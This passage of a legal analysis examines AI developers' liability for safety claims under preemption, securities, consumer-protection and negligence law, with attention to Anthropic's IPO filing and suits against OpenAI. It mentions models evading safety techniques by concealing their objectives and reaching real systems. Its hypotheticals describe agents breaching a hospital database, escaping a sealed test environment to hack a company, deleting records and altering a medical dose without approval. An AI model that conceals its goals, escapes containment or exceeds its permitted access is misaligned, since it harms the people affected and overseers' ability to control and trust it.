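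Whether federal law can override a state's action also depends on the remedy the state seeks. Arkansas's request to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models looks more like regulation of AI development than consumer protection, so even a fairly narrow federal statute might block it.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99–1 on July 1, 2025.

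Hung (2026) considers whether the failed provision would have violated the rule against commandeering, which prevents Congress from ordering states how to govern. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a preemption law must regulate private parties or give them rights. A moratorium without federal rules could be challenged on that ground, though its defenders could argue that it gives developers a right to operate free of state regulation. A statute that replaced state rules with federal duties would be easier to defend.

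In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

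Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft by Senate negotiators would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This would end the voluntary arrangement under which no federal official can stop a release.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. By early December, Congress had not enacted a law generally preempting state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

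If a bill advances, its definitions will matter more than the number of years in its title. For the pending cases, the important questions are whether "state AI law" includes a general consumer statute when it is applied to an AI company, and whether preemption covers claims about statements made before the bill passed.

### Federal challenges in court

The administration's most direct challenge to a state AI law has been in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original Colorado AI law on April 9, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some efforts to promote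 diversity.

This argument does not depend on preemption, and it would not work against SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination. Colorado also replaced the law that the suit originally challenged, and courts normally dismiss a challenge to a law that no longer exists. The case does not appear to have produced a final ruling on the equal-protection claim.

In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI challenged it on free-speech grounds. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore does little to clarify how much power states have over AI. xAI appealed, according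 to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

The Task Force can also argue that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce, an argument that requires no federal statute. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states. A developer challenging SB 53 would have to explain why a rule against lying about catastrophic risk burdens interstate commerce more than the pork ban did.

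The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest test may be xAI's private suit against AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. A district judge refused to block that law, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described xAI's appeal as pending in the Ninth Circuit.

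## Securities law and statements to investors

Securities law is already federal, so the dispute over preemption does not affect it. It applies when a misleading safety claim could influence people who buy or sell a company's securities, such as shares or bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it, and investors can sue over some violations. For most statements, investors must prove some degree of fault, but a company can be liable for an honest mistake in the document it uses to sell shares to the public.

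### Private and listed companies

The SEC can act against a company that has never listed its shares, because the federal fraud rules apply to the sale of any security, including private shares sold to a venture fund. OpenAI was preparing a public offering in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), but those rules already covered any safety claim it had used to raise private money.

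Private companies are exempt mainly from the duty to publish information. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document that describes a company and its risks to prospective shareholders. The notice included little else because the law restricts promotion before a company files publicly. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and listed on Nasdaq on November 19. It must now file regular reports, which its top executives must personally certify, and promptly disclose certain major events.

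A listed company has no general duty to disclose everything an investor might want to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A listed developer may therefore say nothing about a failed safety test unless a specific rule requires disclosure. But if it tells investors that its monitors detect models that try to escape, it cannot leave out the escapes they missed.

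Securities fraud rules can apply to statements outside financial reports. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), an appeals court applied them to a mining company's press release because investors could be expected to rely on it. The rules could apply to a listed developer's system card for the same reason.

SEC staff review registration statements before an offering but do not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that saying otherwise is a crime.

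### How much fault the law requires

| Rule | Statements covered | Who can sue | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Any made in connection with buying or selling securities | SEC and investors who bought or sold | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Those used in offering or selling securities | SEC only | Negligence |
| Section 11, against the company | The registration statement | Investors who bought the registered shares | None |
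| Section 11, against directors, underwriters and others | The registration statement | The same investors | Liable unless they prove diligence |

Courts generally define recklessness under Rule 10b-5 as an extreme departure from reasonable care, with a danger of misleading investors so obvious that the speaker must have known about it. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), a private plaintiff's complaint must also support an inference of guilty knowledge at least as strong as any innocent explanation. Plaintiffs usually have to write the complaint before they can demand the company's documents, so an investor who suspects that a developer ignored its own test results will seldom have those results.

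The SEC needs to prove only negligence under Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). The SEC used these provisions against Boeing in 2022. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing said publicly that the model was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown, although an internal review had found a continuing safety problem with its flight-control software. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

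The SEC's case against Boeing is the closest SEC precedent for a careless claim about a model's safety. However, Section 17(a), the basis for that case, applies only to offers and sales of securities, and paragraph (2) requires the defendant to have obtained money or property by means of the statement. Boeing was selling bonds at the time. A careless safety claim is therefore riskiest while a developer is raising money.

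Section 11 is the strictest rule because it makes a company liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if everyone involved was honest and careful. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Banks know how to check revenue, but they would probably need to hire outside evaluators to check whether a model conceals its objectives. No court has decided how much of that checking a reasonable investigation requires.

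Under Section 11, an investor can recover at most the price paid, capped at the offering price, minus the shares' value at the time of the suit or, if the investor sold them earlier, the sale price. The company can reduce that amount by proving that something other than the false statement caused the fall in price. Two days before listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan for the company and its selling stockholders to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported a final base offering of 980 million shares at $83. If a false safety claim caused the shares to fall $10 below the offering price, the maximum damages would be about $9.8 billion.

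Investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is fairly easy while only registered shares are trading, but it gets much harder once employees and early investors start selling unregistered ones.

### Materiality, opinions and forecasts

Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. For an event that may never happen, courts follow *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh its probability against its magnitude. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a 2% chance of an accident that would halve its value, the expected loss is $10 billion, or 1% of the company's value. This calculation shows why an unlikely accident can be material, though courts don't apply it as a formula.

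Catastrophic-risk claims are easier to challenge under securities law than under consumer law, because a shareholder could lose money if a biological risk rating is wrong and a government halts sales. Vague assurances are hard to challenge under either, since courts often find that no reasonable investor relies on a general commitment to ethics or safety.

The main authority on statements of opinion is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Section 11 case about a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Much as under the FTC's test, a company can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, if the statement contains a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about the company's knowledge or inquiry that make the opinion misleading. However, an AI developer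 that says "we believe our safeguards are adequate" does not imply that every employee agreed.

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company is generally protected from liability in private suits over a forecast if it accompanied the forecast with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. This safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, where buyers have fewer past reports and predictions to compare with the company's forecasts than buyers of an established company's shares do, and the company has a strong reason to be optimistic. Anthropic therefore cannot use the safe harbor for forecasts in its registration statement, though it may be able to use it for later forecasts. Courts can still decide that specific warnings near a forecast in an offering kept it from being misleading.

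### The SEC's cases over false AI claims

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, and some units used another company's technology | Settled in January 2025 with no fine |
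| Nate | Its AI completed purchases in a shopping app | Contract workers allegedly completed them by hand | SEC sued the founder in April 2025; prosecutors brought criminal charges |

Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, so the SEC used rules that protect advisers' clients. Presto was a listed company, and the SEC relied partly on the negligence standard in Section 17(a)(2). It imposed no fine because of Presto's cooperation and poor finances. Nate was private, and its founder allegedly raised more than $42 million from investors with the false claim.

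All four cases concerned whether the AI existed or worked as described, not whether it was safe. Investigators could count how many orders or purchases needed a person. Assessing a claim that a model's safeguards are adequate requires deciding which tests matter and how much risk is acceptable, so the Boeing case is a better guide to safety claims than these four.

### Anthropic's registration statement

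Anthropic gave investors an unusual number of warnings. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. They ran to 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's offering document, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

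The wording of Anthropic's risk disclosures matters more than their length. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also wrote that its most capable models had already demonstrated abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Both statements describe things that have happened, so an investor would find it hard to claim later that Anthropic presented them as remote possibilities.

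In other passages, Anthropic warns that it may become less able to tell whether its models are safe. Its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, which misaligned behavior could undermine. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a further admission that the company might notice a significant acceleration in its development only after it had happened. Because Anthropic told investors that its measurements might fail, these passages would help it defend a sincere safety assessment that proved wrong, but they would not excuse claiming an assessment it never carried out.

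Anthropic updated the warnings on November 2. According to Rijo, it added that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The forecast makes a claim about the company's present estimates that can be checked, and it could attract investors as well as warn them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as AI that improves AI.

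The legal-risk passages cover the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. It also doubted that the insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

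Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He presumably means the sentence saying that "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and elsewhere. That is milder than what Amodei, the chief executive, has said. Nolan notes that he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. But that estimate is public, so an investor would struggle to argue that the softer sentence concealed it. Less severe accidents matter more in court, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

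In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company said little about risks to everyone else. He has identified a gap in the law more than a violation of it, because the SEC's rules require companies to disclose what makes their shares a risky investment. Those rules cover a danger to the public only to the extent that it could also hurt the company or its shareholders.

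Anthropic described its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety, which is probably too vague to support a legal claim. It also made a reassuring statement that is specific enough to check, that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz found in the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A company that advertised such a trust as a safeguard without mentioning the override would be telling investors a half-truth.

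### Two invented statements

A hypothetical developer includes this risk factor in its registration statement: "Our models could access outside systems without permission, which could harm our business." Three months earlier, one of its models had entered a hospital's patient database during a test.

A warning that something "could" happen suggests that it has not happened yet. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over risk factors that presented misuse of users' data as hypothetical when the company knew of an actual case. In a related investor suit, the federal appeals court covering California held in 2023 that such a warning can mislead even if the business has not yet suffered the predicted harm. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. Some other courts are less likely to find such warnings misleading because they read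 risk factors as statements only about the future.

A hospital breach would probably be material, and in California a material breach would probably make the developer liable under Section 11, even if the lawyers who wrote the sentence had never heard of it. The SEC could prove negligence if the lawyers never asked the security team. Rule 10b-5 would be harder to use, because someone responsible for the statement must have known about the breach or recklessly ignored it. Anthropic avoided the problem by writing that its safeguards "have been" circumvented and by describing how four of its models reached real systems.

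The same developer also writes, "We completed every assessment our safety framework requires before releasing each model." This is a false statement of fact, because the developer skipped an outside review for one model. Under Section 11, the company's sincere belief that the statement was true is no defense, but a director who had asked for the review records and received convincing forgeries might have one.

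The dispute would be over whether the missing review was material. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking a framework is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. The review could still be material if large customers had required it in their contracts, or if it would have revealed a danger serious enough to delay the model.

A developer would be safer saying "We believe we complied with our framework in all material respects," provided someone had checked that it did comply. If the developer knew that its compliance depended on a disputed reading of the framework, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.3-Codex, *Omnicare* might require it to disclose that. The developer should also name the version it followed, because these documents change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

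If the developer had instead made the false claim in a blog post long after its offering, Section 11 would not apply. Investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness, so an honest but careless developer would probably not be liable to them.

### Investor suits so far

As of early December 2026, no investor appears to have sued a frontier developer over claims about the safety of its models. Suits over other products give mixed guidance. Tesla shareholders alleged that the company had exaggerated the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software, and a federal judge dismissed their complaint in 2024. Investors also sued Evolv over claims about what its weapons scanners could detect.

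Massey Energy's investors did much better, reaching a $265 million settlement. After an explosion killed 29 workers at one of the company's coal mines in 2010, they alleged that it had misrepresented its safety record, including its injury rates, and a judge let the case proceed. The company had made a measurable claim, a disaster exposed the alleged problem, and the share price fell sharply.

Anthropic's shares dipped below the offering price within a week of listing but stood about 45% above it by December 4, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors who bought in the offering and did not sell during the dip would have almost no damages to claim under Section 11, even if they could prove that a safety statement was false.

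## Liability for careless safety claims

A developer can be liable for a safety claim that its staff sincerely believed but did not properly check. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove at least recklessness, but most other laws on safety claims require less. A regulator can often get an order stopping a false claim without proving any fault. People who want compensation must usually show that the developer was careless, that someone relied on the claim, and that the reliance led to harm.

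### From honest mistake to lie

Suppose a developer tells business customers, "Our agent cannot send files outside your network," and the claim is false. The table shows four versions of what happened inside the company. A law listed in one row generally also covers the worse conduct in the rows below it.

| Fault | What happened | Laws that apply from this level |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Staff tested the agent competently and missed a rare flaw | FTC Act (order to stop); the "fraudulent" branch of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL); express warranty; Section 11 (registration statements) |
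| Negligent | Marketing staff never asked the security team, which had seen the agent send files out | California's False Advertising Law; negligent misrepresentation; civil penalties in Florida; SB 53 (catastrophic risk); Section 17(a)(2) and (3) |
| Reckless | An executive heard that the tests were failing and approved the claim without reading the results | Rule 10b-5; common-law fraud in most states |
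| Knowing | The executive read the results and approved the claim anyway | FTC penalties for practices the company knows the agency has condemned; most criminal fraud |

A large company can fit more than one row, because its security team may know something that its marketing team does not. This split in knowledge hardly matters to a negligence claim, since a careful company would have had one team ask the other. It can decide a fraud case, though, because many courts require that one person both helped make the statement and knew it was false.

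A seller can owe damages for a false safety claim even if it was made innocently. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the California Supreme Court considered a golf training device whose packaging called it "completely safe" and promised that the ball would not hit the player. The ball hit a 13-year-old boy in the head. The jury sided with the sellers, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the Supreme Court affirmed. It held that the safety promise was a factual claim, not puffery, and that the sellers were liable whether or not they had been careless.

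That rule covers sellers of goods, so whether it applies to an AI developer depends partly on whether a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### The False Advertising Law

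California's False Advertising Law forbids untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services if the speaker knew they were untrue or misleading, or would have known by using reasonable care. A company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody in marketing had seen the bad test results, though it could do so by showing that it checked with reasonable care and found no problem.

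The law is narrower than the UCL, which does not require carelessness. It is useful to the state mainly because its penalties, also up to $2,500 per violation, are added to the UCL's. The attorney general pleaded both laws, along with a medical-privacy statute, in his *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) against the company behind Glow, a fertility-tracking app. Glow settled for $250,000. County district attorneys can also enforce both laws, and several joined the California Attorney General in a suit against a magazine-subscription seller. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore face local prosecutors as well as the state.

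The law's sale requirement limits its use against safety claims. A promise on a sign-up page about teen accounts is plainly advertising. A system card is harder to classify, because a developer publishes it partly to inform researchers and partly to reassure customers. The state would have a better case if the developer's sales team sent the card to buyers.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Private plaintiffs can also sue for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that judges developed and that California treats as a form of deceit. A plaintiff there has to prove five elements:

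- The defendant made a false statement about an important past or existing fact.
- The defendant had no reasonable grounds for believing it.
- The defendant intended the plaintiff, or a group including the plaintiff, to rely on it.
- The plaintiff reasonably relied on it.
- That reliance caused the plaintiff harm.

The statement must actually be false, whereas the FTC can act against a true claim that the company had no evidence for.

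The statement must also concern the past or present. In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a dispute over an insurer's promise to pay for car repairs, a California appeals court refused to recognize a claim for a negligent false promise. This protects much of what developers write in their safety frameworks. A developer that promises to hire an auditor and then carelessly fails to has not committed negligent misrepresentation, although it has committed fraud if it never intended to hire one. The statement "An auditor reviews every model" could be negligent misrepresentation because it describes what the company does now.

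Courts also look for a positive assertion about the danger that caused the harm. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club* (1989), an appeals court rejected a claim over a travel guide that recommended a motel, because the guide contained no statement about the neighborhood's safety. Praise for a model's coding in a system card is likewise not a statement about how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

The remaining elements depend on the kind of harm. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, has separate rules for financial loss and physical harm. Section 552 covers financial loss from inaccurate information that a business carelessly supplies to guide other people's business decisions. It protects only the person or limited group the supplier meant to guide, because a single error could otherwise make the supplier liable to strangers for enormous sums. The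 California Supreme Court adopted this limit in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after investors lost money on a computer company whose accounts Arthur Young had audited.

Section 311 covers physical harm and protects more people, including anyone the speaker should expect to be endangered when someone else acts on the information. The speaker can be negligent either in checking the facts or in communicating them.

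The division can leave a deceived customer with no claim under Section 311, the physical-harm rule. A California shopper sued over a label certifying that a company had raised its chickens humanely. The law firm Severson explains that she could not use Section 311 because the chicken had not physically harmed her. A subscriber who pays for a chatbot because of a false safety claim, but suffers no physical harm, is in the same position and would do better under consumer-protection law.

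### A magazine's seal and a school's reference

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman bought shoes with the Good Housekeeping seal and slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. The California Court of Appeal let her sue for negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that the seal implied that an expert had independently examined the shoes, and that a company that endorses a product for profit must use ordinary care. The court rejected Hearst's argument that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, because Hearst had presented itself as having superior knowledge.

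An AI developer has less excuse than Hearst for a careless safety claim, since it built the product and can test it more thoroughly than anyone else. The closest equivalent to Hearst is an outside evaluator that accepts payment and lets a developer advertise the evaluator's approval. An evaluator that only publishes its findings faces less risk of liability, as does a website that carries the developer's advertisement. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal dismissed a reader's claim because the magazine had run an advertisement for the product without endorsing it.

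The court in *Hanberry* refused to hold Hearst liable without fault, noting that Hearst had at most examined samples and that one pair of shoes might be defective even if the design was sound. This reasoning is weaker for AI because a developer usually gives many customers the same model, although its answers vary between conversations. More importantly, a seal gives shoppers one simple message, while a system card may describe many failures and limits. Someone who relied on one favorable sentence would have to explain why they disregarded the rest.

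In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997), the California Supreme Court extended the rule on physical harm to protect people who never received the false information. Officials at several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator, allegedly knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct with students. One recommended him "for an assistant principalship or equivalent position without reservation." Another district hired him, and he allegedly molested a 13-year-old student there.

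The court treated the references as misleading half-truths because they left out the complaints. It held that people who write references owe a duty to third parties not to misrepresent the facts when doing so would create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. The student had almost certainly never seen the references, but she could still sue because the district that hired him had relied on them.

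Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its agent never changes a medical record without a nurse's approval, but carelessly failed to test this. A hospital relies on the card, the agent changes a dose without approval, and a patient is injured. The patient would have a good argument under *Randi W.*, even if they had never heard of the system card. The developer would reply that the court was considering a letter to a prospective employer, not a public document that thousands of companies might use for different purposes. That reply is weaker if the developer marketed the agent to hospitals.

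The school officials argued that liability would stop employers from writing references. The court answered that employers could disclose everything or write a "no comment" letter that confirmed only basic details. Large AI developers do not have the second option for catastrophic risk in California, because SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their assessments, but they can still say nothing about most other risks.

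### A parent, a business and a hacked company

These three imaginary claimants would use different laws even if the same developer had been equally careless toward each.

Suppose a mother reads on a chatbot's sign-up page, "Teen accounts block all self-harm instructions." She lets her 15-year-old son open an account, the chatbot gives him instructions, and he injures himself. She has to show that without the claim she would have refused the account or supervised it. A message to her husband quoting the page would be good evidence. Her son did not need to read the claim, because the developer should have expected it to endanger teenagers like him.

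Proving that the chatbot caused the injury may be harder. The developer will point to the boy's earlier distress and to other sources of the same information. If he died by suicide, it will also argue that suicide is an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. That is a traditional rule, but courts make exceptions to it. Chat records could help the family because they show what he asked and what the model answered.

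A retailer reads in a system card that an agent "asked for confirmation before every deletion in our tests." The retailer pays $400,000 a year for the agent. The agent then deletes the retailer's order records, causing a $3 million loss. The developer had not noticed that its testing software was supplying the confirmations automatically.

The loss is financial, so the retailer needs Section 552. It should be able to show reliance if its purchasing staff cited the card when they approved the deal. It clearly belongs to the intended audience if the developer's salespeople sent the card to those staff. If it found the card online and bought the agent through another company, the developer could argue that it was outside that audience. The retailer might reply that Section 552 protects more people when the law requires someone to provide information, as SB 53 does. But SB 53's reporting duties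 exist to protect the public from catastrophes, not to help retailers choose software.

The retailer can claim what it lost by relying on the statement, but generally not the $5 million it had hoped the agent would save. The developer would point out that the retailer kept no backups, and would probably cite a contract term limiting damages to one year's fees ($400,000). Courts often enforce such limits for ordinary negligence. However, in *Blankenheim v. E.F. Hutton* (1990), a California appeals court refused to let a brokerage use a contract to escape liability for negligent misrepresentation. The developer may also argue that the retailer can recover this kind of financial loss only under the contract, and courts disagree about whether that argument defeats a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

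Suppose a developer announces that it runs dangerous tests in a sealed environment. An agent gets out and breaks into a small hosting company where nobody has read the announcement, and the company spends $200,000 restoring its systems.

Under *Randi W.*, the hosting company would not need to have read the announcement, but someone's reliance on it must have led to the harm. That did not happen here. The agent escaped because the environment was badly built, and it would have escaped even if the developer had announced nothing. The hosting company might argue that officials failed to intervene because they relied on the announcement, but that would be difficult to prove and is far from the usual case.

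The company should sue for ordinary negligence, which concerns how the developer ran the test. California generally requires everyone to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others. To decide whether an exception applies, courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to it, how much a duty would burden the defendant, and whether insurance is available. A developer that tests hacking ability can foresee a hack. When its own agent did the hacking, the developer also cannot blame an independent criminal, as OpenAI does in the Florida State cases.

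The type of loss is again an obstacle. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a months-long gas leak could not recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence. The hosting company would therefore need to persuade a judge that corrupted data is damaged property. It could also sue for public nuisance, but a private plaintiff must show an injury different in kind from the public's. The announcement would still be useful evidence, since it suggests the developer knew a sealed environment was necessary.

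### Florida's negligence and fraud counts

Florida pleads several levels of fault in its suit against OpenAI. In its negligence count, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman failed to design a safe product, test it adequately or warn of its risks. In its gross negligence count, it adds that they acted with conscious disregard for people's lives, mainly because Altman allegedly pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review, and it reserves the right to seek punitive damages. Neither count requires proof that anyone believed a safety claim.

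The Florida Attorney General's Office bases its fraudulent misrepresentation count on the statements that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is central to OpenAI's mission. It alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that the product was unsafe for teenagers.

"Should have known" describes negligence, while the Florida Supreme Court's usual definition of fraud requires knowledge that the statement was false. Some older Florida decisions define knowledge more loosely, so a judge might not dismiss the fraud count for that reason alone. The state may also have chosen fraud to avoid a dispute over whether parents should have trusted an advertisement. In *Butler v. Yusem* (2010), the court held that a fraud victim does not have to show that relying on the false statement was justified, whereas a victim of negligent misrepresentation does. However, fraud requires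 Florida to prove a more culpable state of mind.

The state also has to connect the statements to particular injuries. It alleges that Florida consumers relied on the statements and that minors harmed themselves as a result, but parents made separate decisions and may have seen different advertisements. Most of this problem does not arise under the consumer-protection counts.

OpenAI told Law360 that it was adding safeguards for minors, including a tool to predict a user's age, according to the ABA Journal's report on the suit. The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

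### Rulings in private suits

Few courts have ruled on how negligence law applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a suit against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She held that his mother had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. She also allowed product-liability claims based on the app's design. The company and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

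Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the accusation quickly established that it was false. One of the judge's several reasons for rejecting the claim was that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Anyone alleging careless testing will need an expert to provide that kind of evidence.

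In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The customer had a simple case because he had kept a screenshot, the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot, and his loss was the difference between two fares. A plaintiff challenging a biological-risk rating would have none of those advantages.

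In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action over how much usage Anthropic had promised buyers of its top Claude plans, but found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let the case continue, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Although the case does not concern safety, it shows that a lawsuit over an AI company's advertising can survive a motion to dismiss when customers allege that they did not receive what they paid for.

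The main group of private safety cases is in San Francisco, where families are suing OpenAI over deaths and self-harm (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits there. One of them, over the death of a 15-year-old, also accuses OpenAI of negligence. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI was negligent in any of these cases.

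### The nonprofits' suit of November 12

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a San Francisco judge to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they challenge under the UCL:

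- AI systems that improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance. They cite the executives' frightening statements, such as Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world," to show what the companies knew, not to show deception. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, also quotes Elon Musk's 2023 warning of "civilization destruction." Such remarks make it hard for a company to claim that it never considered the danger, but a general prediction does not prove that the company knew a particular test was unsafe.

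The nonprofits first need standing, the right to bring the case. Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits under the UCL and the False Advertising Law to people who have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the violation. The attorney general is exempt, so Bonta does not have to show such a loss in his suit over OpenAI's testing.

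According to Swenson, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address harms that each company's models threatened to cause. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy that it believed interfered with medical care. The court held that an organization has standing if it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit.

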